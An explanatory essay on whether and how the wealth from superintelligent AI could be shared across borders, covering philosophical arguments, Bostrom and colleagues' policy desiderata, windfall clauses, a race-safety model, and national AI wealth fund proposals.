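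AI developers benefit from this system and control a technology that could offset some of the damage, so on this view they should help, even if governments have the main responsibility. Philosophers disagree about how much equality global justice requires, but the paper argues that today's economy fails to meet even the less demanding standards. The claim is strongest for people whom the rules harm, and it would weaken if governments reformed the rules. This argument is also less specific to AI than the one from shared knowledge, since an oil company or a bank may benefit from the same injustices.

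Nearly all of these arguments support a poor farmer's claim to a share, so disagreement about one of them makes little difference. Well-off people in countries without leading AI companies have a much weaker claim. They have one claim because they bear risk, and perhaps another because they contributed to knowledge, but it isn't clear that either entitles them to much. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh hold that everyone should get something significant, that some people should get more than others, and that nobody has a moral right to keep all the benefits.

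### What would a libertarian owe?

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick argues that whether a distribution is just depends on how it came about. People are entitled to what they acquired fairly or received through voluntary exchange, and the state may redistribute it only to correct earlier wrongs such as theft or fraud. On this view, an AI developer that bought its chips, paid its staff and sold subscriptions to willing customers is entitled to its fortune. Nozick also discusses a medical researcher who makes a new drug from easily available chemicals and sells it only on his own terms. He argues that the researcher leaves nobody worse off, because the drug wouldn't exist without him.

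The analogy with AI is imperfect, because a new drug doesn't usually put millions of people out of work or risk killing those who never take it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also question how one person's act of inventing something can oblige billions of others to leave it alone.

Even on Nozick's view, outsiders have some claims. Developers would have to make amends if they obtained data or minerals unjustly. Nozick also thought that patents shouldn't exclude people who invent the same thing independently, and that a time limit on patents could roughly reflect how long independent discovery would have taken. The leading AI companies are only a few months apart, so exclusive rights limited in this way would be brief.

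Most importantly, libertarians take the right not to be harmed very seriously. A libertarian could reject all five of Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's arguments and still think that a developer owes the girl in Azerbaijan compensation, or has no right to endanger her at all. Nozick doesn't object to voluntary gifts, so a company would still be free to do what Volvo did.

### Does justice stop at the border?

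Thomas Nagel defends a different limit in *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005). He thinks we owe economic justice only to people who live under the same state. A state forces its laws on its citizens and claims to act in their name, so it must be able to justify the inequalities those laws produce. Trade bodies such as the World Trade Organization don't rule individuals in this way. On this view, Americans may have a claim of justice to a share of the United States' AI wealth, but Azerbaijanis don't.

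Nagel still accepts a duty to help people who face starvation, severe malnutrition or early death from easily preventable disease, wherever they live. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh quote him on this duty to support their human-rights argument. A follower of Nagel could agree that a developer or its government should supply a life-saving AI doctor to a poor country. She could also accept compensation for risk, since the duty not to harm people applies across borders too. She would reject the arguments from the luck of birth and from global economic injustice, at least as grounds for narrowing the gap between countries once nobody is destitute.

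Superintelligence could undermine Nagel's limit. If it led to a singleton that made laws for the whole world and claimed to act for everyone, then by his own reasoning economic justice would apply globally. The case is less clear if a leading country merely controlled access to the best AI. That country would have great power over foreigners without claiming to represent them, and it seems odd that it should owe them less because it makes no such claim.

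### Would sharing discourage invention?

If developers must share what they earn, they may have less reason to build. Suppose a project costs $10 billion and has a 20% chance of earning $100 billion. The expected return is $20 billion, so investors go ahead. If they had to give away 30% of the earnings, they could still expect $14 billion. At 50% they would only break even, and at 60% they could expect only $8 billion, so the project would stop.

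Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that inventors should get a fair return, both because they deserve one and because everybody benefits from further inventions. Article 27 also protects the material interests of people who produce scientific work. So the worry about incentives limits how much developers should give away, but doesn't show that they owe nothing.

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), William Nordhaus estimated that innovators had captured only about 2% of the value of their innovations to society, with most of the rest going to consumers. This suggests that a small share of the gains can be enough incentive to innovate, but also that markets spread much of the gain without any special duty to share it. His figures are for the United States, however, and we can learn little from them about people who can't afford the products.

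The limit also depends on the size of the prize. If superintelligence raised the prize from $100 billion to $100 trillion, with the same cost and odds, investors could give away 99.95% of it and still break even on average. But they would want a profit, and would move their money to any rival that didn't have to share. Applying the duty to every developer would prevent that.

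## How much sharing would be enough?

People who agree that outsiders have a claim to a share can still disagree about its size. A socialist might want equal incomes worldwide, while a libertarian might think developers owe only compensation for the risks they impose. They are unlikely to settle this before superintelligence arrives. Bostrom and colleagues therefore look for policies that both should favour more strongly in a world with superintelligence than they do today.

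### Starting from different politics

They call their method a "vector field" approach. A vector field has an arrow at every point, like a map of the wind. In their version, each point is a political view, and the arrow shows which way its holder should move if superintelligence is coming. In their notation, *X* is the weight a person now gives to an aim such as economic equality, *Y* is a set of unusual conditions that superintelligence would create, and *f*ʏ(*X*) is the weight she should give to that aim under those conditions.

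Suppose three voters rate the importance of helping foreigners at 0, 2 and 6 out of 10. If *f* adds 1 to each rating, the ratings become 1, 3 and 7. The voters disagree as much as before, but all of them want to help more. If *f* multiplies each rating by 1.5, the ratings become 0, 3 and 9, and the first voter still doesn't care. So it matters whether the new conditions give people who start with no concern a reason to help. Unlike appeals to generosity, appeals to self-interest can do this.

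The method works only if the new conditions push many different views in similar directions. Otherwise, as Bostrom and colleagues admit, *f* would be "nothing more than a lookup table". They also leave out advice that would be bad for everyone if everyone took it. For example, if superintelligence gave two countries more reason to attack each other, it would be terrible policy to advise both to attack more, even though the advice would apply consistently to both.

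One reader's summary, *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, interprets the method as assuming that facts matter separately from values. A commenter replies that the facts must also matter to different people in a shared way. Someone who cares about material consumption and someone who cares about dignity and relationships could draw almost unrelated lessons from the same economic boom. This good objection suggests that the method is most reliable for things like food and medicine, which people of nearly every political view value.

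### Insurance while nobody knows who will win

Most people value an extra dollar less as they get richer. Suppose a woman has a 10% chance of an income of $1 million a year and a 90% chance of $1,000. Her average is $100,900. But if every doubling of income is worth the same to her, the gamble is worth only as much as a guaranteed income of 1,000,000⁰·¹ × 1,000⁰·⁹, or about $2,000. She would be better off under a scheme that taxed the winners and guaranteed her $10,000, even if it wasted most of the money.

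Bostrom and colleagues think this is also true of power. Most people, they say, would rather be certain of power over their own life than have a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of power over none, even though both options average one life. Bostrom and colleagues therefore want any arrangement to guarantee individuals some power, perhaps through inalienable rights.

The people who run AI companies and governments may be more willing than most to take the gamble, especially if they have spent decades seeking power. Self-interest also gives likely winners little reason to insure a farmer in Kenya, who has almost no chance of winning, so her claim to a share has to rest on something else.

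### Fortunes that change hands

Superintelligence could make wealth and influence more unequal, which Bostrom and colleagues call concentration. It could also change who is rich and who is poor, which they call permutation. They want enough continuity to limit both.

Suppose Anna owns 90 units of wealth and Ben owns 10. If Anna ends up with all 100, wealth has become more concentrated. If they swap fortunes, wealth is as unequal as before, but Ben is now the richer one. If they draw lots for the two fortunes, each gets 50 on average, so Ben's expected wealth rises and Anna's falls. But one of them will still have 90 and the other 10, and people who want to help the poor usually want to narrow that gap rather than change who is poor.

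Investors normally protect themselves against sudden changes by spreading their money across many investments. That may not work here, because outsiders often can't buy into private companies and a new industry may gain most of its value before they notice it. Some people will also bet everything on one technology, and those who get lucky will overtake even the richest cautious investor. The new ranking of wealth could last a very long time, because parents can pass on shares to their children more easily than talent, and owners who live for centuries could keep their shares throughout.

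Continuity appeals most to people with something to lose. A farmer living on $1,000 a year might welcome a random draw. Bostrom and colleagues also give a reason for continuity that applies to her, which is that insurance and social safety nets can pay out only if the institutions behind them still work. This supports protecting courts, banks and tax offices during the transition, but it is a weak argument for preserving today's distribution of wealth.

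### A tiny share of an enormous economy

Epsilon-magnanimity is the condition that at least a tiny share of vast resources goes to inexpensive aims that hardly anyone opposes for reasons other than cost. The name comes from the Greek letter epsilon, which mathematicians use for a positive number that can be as small as you like. A basic income for everyone is one such aim, and keeping elephants in the wild might be another. The condition would not resolve a conflict between two religions that each demand sole control of the same hill, because no amount of money can satisfy both.

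Bostrom and colleagues illustrate the idea with a planner who cares mostly about people who like cheap meat, but also a little about animals. Suppose that ending factory farming costs $1 trillion a year. If the planner will spend 1% of annual output on animals, she ends it once output reaches $100 trillion. If she will spend only 0.01%, she waits until output reaches $10 quadrillion, and if she will spend nothing, she never ends it.

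Now suppose a state has an output of $100 quadrillion a year, nearly 800 times what the whole world produces today. It divides a share of this equally among the world's 8.3 billion people, some of whom otherwise live on $1,000 a year:

| Share given away | Payment per person | Total income of someone with $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $1,000 |
| 0.1% | $12,000 | $13,000 |
| 1% | $120,000 | $121,000 |
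| 10% | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |

Raising the share from zero to 0.1% lifts a very poor person's income to a little below the world's current average output per person. Raising it from 1% to 10% makes a rich person much richer. If every doubling of income were worth the same, the two steps would be about equally valuable, because the first doubles income 3.7 times and the second 3.3 times. If each doubling is worth half as much as the last, the first step is worth about 125 times as much as the second. This second assumption is more realistic for needs that money can largely satisfy, such as food, vaccines and a dry house.

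When wealth is this great, Bostrom and colleagues would therefore worry less about raising average generosity than about the chance that it is zero. On the second assumption, a guaranteed 0.1% is better than a coin flip between 10% and nothing, even though the coin flip gives fifty times as much on average. On the first assumption, the coin flip is better, so their advice depends on destitution being much worse than a modest income.

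The paper gives several reasons to want a guaranteed minimum. Many people have wishes that take few resources to fulfil, and a minimum would fulfil them. Someone unsure which moral theory is right could give each theory some seats in an imaginary "moral parliament", where even a small party could win concessions that take almost nothing from the others. Most of us would also like to avoid being what the paper calls "a complete jerk".

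Either one generous ruler or many independent owners could provide the minimum, but relying on many is safer. If each owner has a 50% chance of giving nothing, a single owner leaves a 50% chance that nobody gives. With ten owners who decide independently, that chance falls to about 0.1%. Bostrom makes a similar point in his 2025 paper on open global investment. If one slightly generous person ended up with 1,000 galaxies and gave away 0.1%, every living person could have about ten solar systems. But owners may not decide independently. In an arms race, for example, they might all feel they can't spare anything.

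### Forty thousand dollars each

Bostrom and colleagues also give a more down-to-earth example, in which 5% of world output pays everyone $40,000 a year and provides excellent healthcare and other services. Their calculation covers only the cash, which for the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018 would require a world output of about $6 quadrillion, 50 to 75 times that of 2017.

The world now has about 8.30 billion people, according to Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), so paying everyone $40,000 a year would cost $332 trillion annually. That is more than two and a half times this year's world output, which the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) projects at $126.3 trillion. For 5% of output to cover the payments, output would have to reach $6.64 quadrillion, about 53 times its current level.

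An economy that grows at a yearly rate *g* takes ln(*M*)/ln(1 + *g*) years to become *M* times as large. At 3% growth, the world would need 134 years. At 30%, a rate that the researcher Tom Davidson used to define "explosive" growth in a 2021 report, it would need about 15. Smaller shares take longer:

| Share of output given away | Output needed, as a multiple of today's | Years at 3% growth | Years at 30% growth |
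|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 53 | 134 | 15 |
| 1% | 263 | 188 | 21 |
| 0.26% | 1,011 | 234 | 26 |
| 0.1% | 2,629 | 266 | 30 |

Cutting the share from 5% to 0.1% delays the full payment by only 15 years if the economy grows by 30% a year, but by more than a century if it grows by 3%. Slow growth also leaves more time for the population to rise. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projects a peak of 10.6 billion people in 2092. The country-by-country total would then be 28% higher than today's, which would add about eight years at 3% growth.

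The figures also depend on how one measures output. Many goods are cheaper in poor countries, and adjusting for this puts the world economy at $222.8 trillion. It would then have to grow only 30-fold, which would take 115 years at 3% growth or 13 at 30%. But $40,000 buys less than it did when Bostrom and colleagues chose the figure. Matching its original value would raise the multiple from 53 to about 70, adding nine or ten years at 3% growth and about one at 30%.

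Bostrom and colleagues think the case for a basic income would be much stronger in such an economy, because the payments would be larger and take a smaller share of output. It would also matter less if people stopped working, since machines would do most of the work.

They defend 5% on the grounds that it is half the average rate at which the ten richest Americans give. Governments give far less to foreigners. According to the OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries that keeps the official aid statistics, the main donor governments gave 0.26% of their national income in 2025, down from 0.34% the year before. At 0.26%, even an economy 53 times the size of today's would provide about $2,080 per person. That would transform the lives of the poorest, but it is far less than $40,000.

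### If the boom doesn't come

The world is on the slow path. In October the IMF forecast growth of 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). AI investment is supporting that growth, but only 32 countries now account for 95% of it, compared with 54 in April. The IMF also warns that investment could collapse if AI seems less profitable than people had hoped.

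The argument for settling for a tiny share works only if there is a boom. At today's output, 0.1% would give each person about $15 a year, 1% would give $152 and 10% would give $1,520. For someone living on $1,000, the difference between 1% and 10% would matter far more than the difference between nothing and 0.1%. Outsiders who accept a promise of 0.1% are therefore betting on explosive growth, which they would not be doing if they were promised a fixed standard of living. A promise that starts at a higher percentage and falls as the world gets richer would protect them better if growth falls short, and would cost donors little if it doesn't.

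Bostrom raises similar doubts himself. The "bonanza" might not appear, for instance if someone else already has a claim to the galaxies. States, charities and philanthropists might behave differently after such a huge change. He also thinks the prospect may seem too unreal beforehand to offer much comfort. A government that fears losing the race is unlikely to be reassured by a calculation that its citizens will get ten solar systems each. Bostrom suggests shares in AI companies would be more reassuring, partly because people could watch their value go up.

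### Things that cannot grow for everyone

A guaranteed income can pay for medicine and a good flat, but not for a higher place in society, because one person can rise only if another falls. In *Is More Always Better?* (1998), Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked people at Harvard's School of Public Health to choose between imaginary worlds. About half preferred to have half as much real income if that made them richer than others. This was only a questionnaire, but the responses suggest that a minimum income, however high, would leave many people dissatisfied. Bostrom accepts that many people want things like status and that no amount of wealth can satisfy them all.

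One reply, from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, is that people compare themselves in many ways. A mediocre earner can be the best tenor in her choir, and a richer society has room for more choirs. This reply works reasonably well for status but not for political influence, since everyone lives under the same laws. An owner with $40 billion a year can spend as much on persuading voters as a million people who each receive $40,000 and spend all of it on politics. Limits on campaign spending would help more than a larger allowance would.

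The power to run one's own life is different, because everybody can have it at once. This is probably why Bostrom and colleagues want guaranteed rights as well as income.

### Living on a gift

The philosopher Philip Pettit offers a deeper objection to relying on generosity. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defends an old idea of freedom as non-domination. A person is dominated if somebody else can interfere in her choices at will and without answering to her, even if he never interferes. A slave with a kind master may do as she pleases, but she still has to keep him in a good mood. On this view, people who live on an AI company's generosity are not free, however large the payments. They would have good reason to avoid criticising the company.

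Donors can change their minds quickly. Aid from the main donor countries fell by 23.1% after inflation in 2025, the largest drop on record, according to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026). American aid fell by 56.9%, to $29.0 billion, even though the American economy grew by 2.1% that year. The American government has also dismantled its aid agency, USAID. DW reports that the United States now gives the least of the 34 donors relative to the size of its economy.

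The same figures offer some support for epsilon-magnanimity. No donor stopped giving, eight maintained or increased their aid, and four gave more than 0.7% of national income. Even the United States gave a little under 0.1%, which would be plenty in a rich enough economy. But a family needs enough to live on every year, and a good year can't make up for a bad one that came before it. The OECD expects aid to fall by another 5.8% in 2026.

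Defenders of a guaranteed minimum can answer that nobody is completely independent. A worker relies on her employer, and a pensioner relies on taxpayers who could vote to cut her pension. But Pettit objects to power that the people under it cannot control, and a pensioner has some control because she votes too. Foreign recipients lack that control because they can't vote in the donor country. They would be less dependent if they owned the assets that funded their payments, or could enforce the payments in a court that the donor didn't control. Either safeguard would help only while the donor still obeyed courts and respected property, and a government with a decisive strategic advantage could stop doing both.

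## How could the profits be shared across borders?

Under a windfall clause, a firm would sign a contract to share very large profits before it earned them, so that people would be less dependent on its goodwill later. Bostrom proposed the idea first, according to the EA Forum's *Windfall Clause*. In *Superintelligence*, he suggested that shareholders could keep all profits up to some very high ceiling, such as a trillion dollars a year, and that all of humanity could share the rest. He thought signing would cost a firm almost nothing, because hardly any firm would ever earn that much.

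### A contract signed in advance

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) describes how such a contract might look. Its profit thresholds are percentages of world output, so they rise as the economy grows. The illustrative schedule works like income tax brackets. A firm pays nothing on yearly pre-tax profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that.

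Suppose a firm's profits reach 2% of this year's world output of $126.3 trillion, or $2.53 trillion. It pays nothing on the first $126 billion, $11.4 billion on the next $1.14 trillion and $252.6 billion on the remaining $1.26 trillion. The total is $264 billion, or 0.209% of world output and about 10% of the firm's profits. That is roughly nine times US foreign aid in 2025, but only $32 per person worldwide.

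| Firm's profits as a share of world output | Payment | Share of the firm's profits | Payment per person worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $1.3 billion | 0.5% | $0.15 |
| 1% | $11.4 billion | 0.9% | $1.37 |
| 2% | $264 billion | 10% | $32 |
| 10% | $2.28 trillion | 18% | $275 |

The higher rates apply only to profits above each threshold, so a firm always keeps more by earning more. If it had to pay 20% of all its profits once they passed 1% of world output, one extra dollar of profit would cost it more than $240 billion, so it would keep its profits below that threshold.

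In 2020 these thresholds looked remote. Apple's 2018 profits were about 0.06% of world output, and Saudi Aramco was the only firm above 0.1%. The chipmaker Nvidia now probably earns the largest profits that come mainly from AI. It earned $65.3 billion in a single quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). At that rate it would earn $261 billion a year, or 0.21% of world output. It would then owe about $1.3 billion a year under the schedule, or slightly more based on its pre-tax profits. Its profits would still have to grow almost fivefold to reach the 20% bracket.

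Nvidia sells chips rather than models, so a profit-sharing clause signed only by model developers would not cover it. In *The Missing Institution*, an essay for the nonprofit Windfall Trust, Yelizarova warns that the money from AI could also end up with cloud providers or with ordinary companies that quietly automate their work. She adds that firms can shift, hide or reinvest profits. Amazon, for example, grew for years while reporting hardly any profit.

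### Would the contract hold?

Company directors have legal duties to their shareholders, but courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, allow reasonable donations that directors believe will help the company, for instance by winning goodwill. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that judges should value a windfall clause based on what was known when the firm signed it. They compare it to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005. He eventually made more than $5.3 billion from them, which would have been an absurd salary at a company worth about $100 million, but nobody knew in 2005 that the options would be worth so much.

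The Windfall Clause gives an example in which a firm has a 1% chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060 onwards. If the firm discounts future costs by 10% a year, the promise costs it about $650 million today, which is not vastly more than the $447 million in cash that the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. A windfall clause is easiest to defend in court as a reasonable donation when aload of such profits seems unlikely or distant, so the argument was easier to make in 2020 than it is now. If a firm had a 10% chance of owing the same amount from five years' time, the promise would cost it about $290 billion, and its directors would struggle to call that reasonable.

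Once a firm had signed, shareholders would have about three years to challenge the clause under Delaware law. The organisation due to receive the money could sue if the firm didn't pay. O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest ways to stop firms from avoiding payment. The contract could cover a firm's subsidiaries, and if the firm sold its AI business to a company that hadn't signed, the sale price would count as profit.

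They worry more that a firm with a windfall would be among the most powerful organisations in the world, and might bribe or threaten the people who enforce contracts. They suggest giving the recipients shares in the firm, making the firm pay their lawyers, and letting them use any AI that would give the firm an advantage in court. These measures would help as long as the firm was still willing to go to court.

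They leave open who should receive the money, but sketch some options. Experts could fund whichever projects improve lives most cheaply, or a trust could treat every living person as an equal beneficiary. If the $264 billion went only to the roughly 800 million people who live on less than $3 a day, each would get $330 a year, or about 90 cents a day, instead of the $32 a year they would get if it were split equally among everyone. But a scheme that pays only the poorest gives most voters in rich countries no personal reason to defend it. Under either option, the recipients would get money but no control over the AI, and O'Keefe and colleagues recommend that any shares they receive carry no votes.

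### Sharing the prize to slow the race

A windfall clause might also make AI development safer, if Bostrom is right that sharing the prize makes the race less intense. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) tests this with a mathematical model. Each firm has a capability, which is how fast it could build transformative AI if it ignored safety, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a firm down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The firm with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the chance of avoiding a disaster that would leave every firm with nothing.

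The model also includes enmity, a number for how much firms hate losing. At an enmity of 0.5, a firm considers a rival's victory half as bad as a disaster. When all firms know one another's capabilities, the winner's safety equals its lead in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.4, so there is a 60% chance of disaster.

Now suppose every firm has promised half the prize to good causes, and thinks that money going to those causes is only a fifth as bad as a disaster. Each firm minds losing less, because half the prize goes to the same causes whoever wins. Effective enmity falls to 0.28 and safety rises to 0.72. The winner's expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.65 even though it gives away half the prize, because it is much more likely to avoid the disaster. If firms promised about 65% of the prize, the risk would disappear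 and the winner's expected payoff would rise to 0.87.

Bova and colleagues find that firms gain from joining under a wide range of assumptions, and most often when the race is most dangerous. Firms also rarely want to leave once they know who is ahead. The exception is a leader so far ahead that it can already take full safety precautions. That firm would give away money and get nothing in return, which is a problem if it is also the firm most likely to have a windfall.

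These results depend on large pledges. Under O'Keefe and colleagues' schedule, a firm whose profits equal 2% of world output would give away only about 10% of them. In the example above, a 10% pledge cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 56%. The model also assumes that firms recognise the danger and trust the winner to pay. Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause should take effect only if every competitor signs, which would stop investors from moving their money to rivals that hadn't signed. But this condition would also let any single company block the arrangement.

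*A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes the assumption that rivals will like the winner's donations. Suppose an AI company's founder runs it and owns 10%. Without a windfall clause, she can spend 10% of the profits as she likes. If the company must donate half its profits and she chooses the recipients, she keeps 5% for herself and directs another 50%. She couldn't spend the donations on herself, but she could probably fund political causes, which her rivals may detest.

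By the same equations, if the winner is perfectly happy with the donations but its rivals consider them 80% as bad as a disaster, a 50% pledge raises effective enmity from 0.5 to 0.65. Safety then falls from 0.4 to 0.31, so the clause makes a disaster more likely.

One commenter replied that O'Keefe and colleagues' designs all send the money to a body that the developer doesn't control. The post's author answered that no firm seemed to have set up a legally binding trust of this kind, and that managers would have a lot of say over any trust they did set up. Firms could address both concerns by all naming the same recipients in advance. Equal cash payments to everyone would leave a chief executive very little to decide.

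As of December 2026, no leading AI company is known to have adopted a windfall clause. OpenAI introduced something similar in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything beyond that going to its nonprofit parent. It dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025. The OpenAI Foundation's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* now lists windfall mechanisms among the ideas worth studying.

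### A dividend for everyone

*The Windfall Trust* describes a fund in which everyone born on earth would own a share. The proposal grew out of work at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology. Yelizarova proposes that the fund start with regular payments to the poorest communities and expand as money comes in. She wants people to have a legal right to their share, so that the payments aren't charity.

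She compares two existing funds. Alaska pays each resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund, typically $1,000 to $2,000, but residents don't own the fund and the state can cut the payment. In 2016 the governor cut it roughly in half. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians pays its members $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year from casino revenue. Tribal law protects these payments, and a trust holds children's shares until they grow up.

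Giving people shares they can sell is riskier. In the 1990s Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Most people needed cash and knew little about markets, so they sold their vouchers cheaply, and a few buyers became enormously rich. A similar scheme worked better in Czechoslovakia, which Yelizarova attributes to public education and a more stable economy. A person living on $2 a day would have good reason to sell a claim on 2040's AI profits for a month's food, so a global fund would probably have to forbid such sales.

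Yelizarova considers several sources of money, including shares in AI companies, national taxes and a charge on firms that replace many of their workers with AI. None is in place. Windfall has since moved towards advising governments, and CSIS's *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown* calls it a "policy accelerator".

### Funds for one country

Most current plans are for public wealth funds, which are publicly owned investment funds whose returns go to citizens or public services. OpenAI suggested one in an April 2026 document on economic policy. According to the passages that Futurism quotes, the fund would give "every citizen" a stake in growth from AI. It would invest in both AI companies and firms that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI left governments and AI companies to work out where the initial money would come from.

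OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". According to OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the company received more than 400 responses and in August announced grants to 14 independent projects. The blog Werd I/O quotes a Financial Times report that Sam Altman was more specific in early private talks with the Trump administration. He reportedly suggested a 5% public stake in OpenAI and thought other leading AI companies should do the same, but neither this suggestion nor the paper commits OpenAI to pay anything.

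On 18 June, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for ten times as much, a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, paid in shares. The Trusted Professional, an accountants' newspaper, reports that it would apply to companies with more than $200 million in receipts from AI-related activities. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the senator's office, says a seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would use the fund's shares to vote against harmful decisions. Companies with both AI and other businesses would have to separate the two. Each year the fund would pay out 5% of its value, or more than $1,000 for everyone in America.

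The bill had no other official cosponsors in June, according to Fortune (2026), and has not become law. President Trump has also proposed public stakes in AI companies, without saying how large they should be. His commerce secretary supports a national fund, while his treasury secretary would put the shares into Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for American children.

Sanders wants his AI sovereign wealth fund to provide both money and control, but the two aims conflict. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) praises both aims but disagrees with him about how to achieve them. Companies that reinvest their profits pay small dividends or none, so the fund might have to sell shares to make its yearly payments. Selling 5% of its shares each year would cut its stake from 50% to about 30% in a decade. Voters might also resent any safety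 rule that reduced their cheque. If AI shares fell, families that relied on the cheque would lose money too, although Sanders says that companies would bear the losses.

### Taxes and foreign aid

A government could tax the profits and send some of the money abroad. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxes have more democratic legitimacy than a private contract and are harder to avoid, and they would let a well-designed global tax replace their clause. Firms might need such a rule anyway, because a 50% clause and a tax of more than 50% on the same profits would together exceed those profits.

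But national taxes mostly benefit the country that collects them. The US federal corporate tax rate is 21%, so an American firm with profits equal to 2% of world output would owe about $530 billion. The federal government spent around $7 trillion in 2025, including $29 billion, or about 0.4%, on foreign aid. If the same share of the new revenue went abroad, it would come to $2.2 billion, or about 28 cents for each person outside the United States.

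A global tax would need the agreement of the countries where the companies are based. More than 130 countries agreed on a 15% minimum tax for large companies in 2021, but in January 2026 they exempted US-based groups from its main rules. That tax let governments keep what they collected, and it would be much harder to win support for one that sent the money abroad. Smaller schemes have worked. In 2006 France began charging air passengers a levy that helped pay for medicines in poor countries through an international fund, Unitaid.

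### Acting before the profits arrive

In the Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution*, Saffron Huang and Sam Manning object that a windfall clause does nothing until wealth is extremely concentrated. By then the firm might be able to ignore the contract. Governments might also step in long before that point. The American government broke up the Bell System, which once ran most American telephones, though its revenue in the 1970s was at most about 0.4% of world output. A clause that pays large sums only when profits pass 1% of world output may therefore never pay them.

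Under the clause, a firm with profits equal to 10% of world output would give away about 18% of those profits. Huang and Manning understate this as about 1.81% of profits, but that figure is a share of world output.

They prefer "predistribution", which means giving more people a chance to earn from AI in the first place. Governments could reward tools that help workers do more instead of replacing them, and companies could make sure a model works well in many languages before releasing it. Other proposals include investing in internet connections, pooling computing power and listing companies on stock markets so that more people can own shares. A farmer in Malawi who gets good advice in Chichewa can grow more maize this season, whereas a windfall might not come for decades.

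Many of these measures depend on people still having work worth paying for. If AI eventually does nearly everything better and more cheaply, a language course or a tool for bookkeepers will raise few incomes, and what people own will matter much more. Huang and Manning accept that redistribution may still be necessary. Predistribution seems the better use of money now, partly because it would do some good even if the boom never came.

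### The people left out

Sanders justifies the fund by saying that AI rests on "the collective knowledge of humanity", but the fund would pay only people in America, who are about 4% of humanity. If the same total were divided among everyone in the world, each person would get about $42. OpenAI's phrase "every citizen" is narrower still, since it seems to leave out immigrants who aren't US citizens. The Windfall Trust's *How Trump and Sanders would take AI stocks* raises international inequality as a problem with both Sanders's and Trump's plans.

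Canada, Britain, South Korea and Saudi Arabia are among the other countries that have begun planning wealth funds focused on AI, according to a July report by Fortune (2026). These four and the United States have about one-fifteenth of the world's people. Even if China also shared its AI profits with all its citizens, more than three-quarters of the world's people would be left out, including nearly everyone in Africa and South Asia. The call-centre agent in Manila could lose her job to an American model and get nothing from any of these funds, while a banker in New York got his $1,000.

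Foreigners don't vote, so politicians don't need to share the profits with them. A company has somewhat more reason to share them, since it has customers and staff in many countries and may want to avoid hostile laws there. A company is therefore more likely than a government to promise foreigners a share, but its home government could still tax the money away or stop it from leaving the country.

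A company's promise to share profits abroad would be more believable if it handed something over before it got rich. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest bonds that turn into shares only if the company earns windfall profits. If an independent trust already held those bonds, sharing the profits wouldn't depend on the company's later generosity. They also suggest spreading the money among trusts in several countries, so that no single government could seize it all, and giving outside watchdogs a contractual right to sue managers who misuse it.

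The company would still be in one country. In 2021 the United States froze about $7 billion that Afghanistan's central bank held in New York, and it could do the same to shares in an American company. A trust could protect itself by gradually exchanging its AI shares for other assets around the world. But if AI companies took over most of the economy, the trust would have sold the shares its beneficiaries needed.

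Starting regular payments early would test the promise while the sums are small. Under the schedule, Nvidia would pay $1.3 billion, enough to give about four million very poor people $330 a year. If the company found a way to avoid paying, or its government blocked the transfers, the recipients would find out long before their lives depended on the money.

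## Who should own and run the projects that build it?

The owners of an AI project have a right to its profits, so they need not rely on anyone's promise to share, and they may get a vote as well. Five designs for such a project come up most often. They are a national project like the one that built the atomic bomb, a joint laboratory like CERN in Geneva, a consortium of governments like the satellite organisation Intelsat, a project run by the United Nations, and open global investment (OGI), Bostrom's plan for regulated companies whose shares investors worldwide can buy. Roughly, they compare like this:

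| Model | Who gains | Who decides | Security | Speed | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National project | One country's citizens | Its government | Fairly strong | Fast once funded | Moderate, mainly in an emergency |
| Joint laboratory | Member countries | Members, one vote each | Weak | Slow | Low |
| Consortium | Members, by investment | Members, by weighted vote | Medium | About two years to set up | Low, but higher after a scare |
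| UN-run project | Everyone, in principle | Nearly 200 governments | Weak | Very slow | Very low |
| OGI | Shareholders and the host's treasury | Companies and the host government | As good as the companies' own | Immediate | High |

### One government in charge

The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs in about three years. A government that built AGI the same way could gather the best researchers and most of the chips in one secure project, and would need nobody else's agreement about what to do with the result. The Manhattan Project had very little oversight. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew it existed, and Bostrom notes that Harry Truman, the vice-president, did not know until after Roosevelt died. Despite the secrecy, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came with the British team, gave the Soviet Union detailed plans of the bomb.

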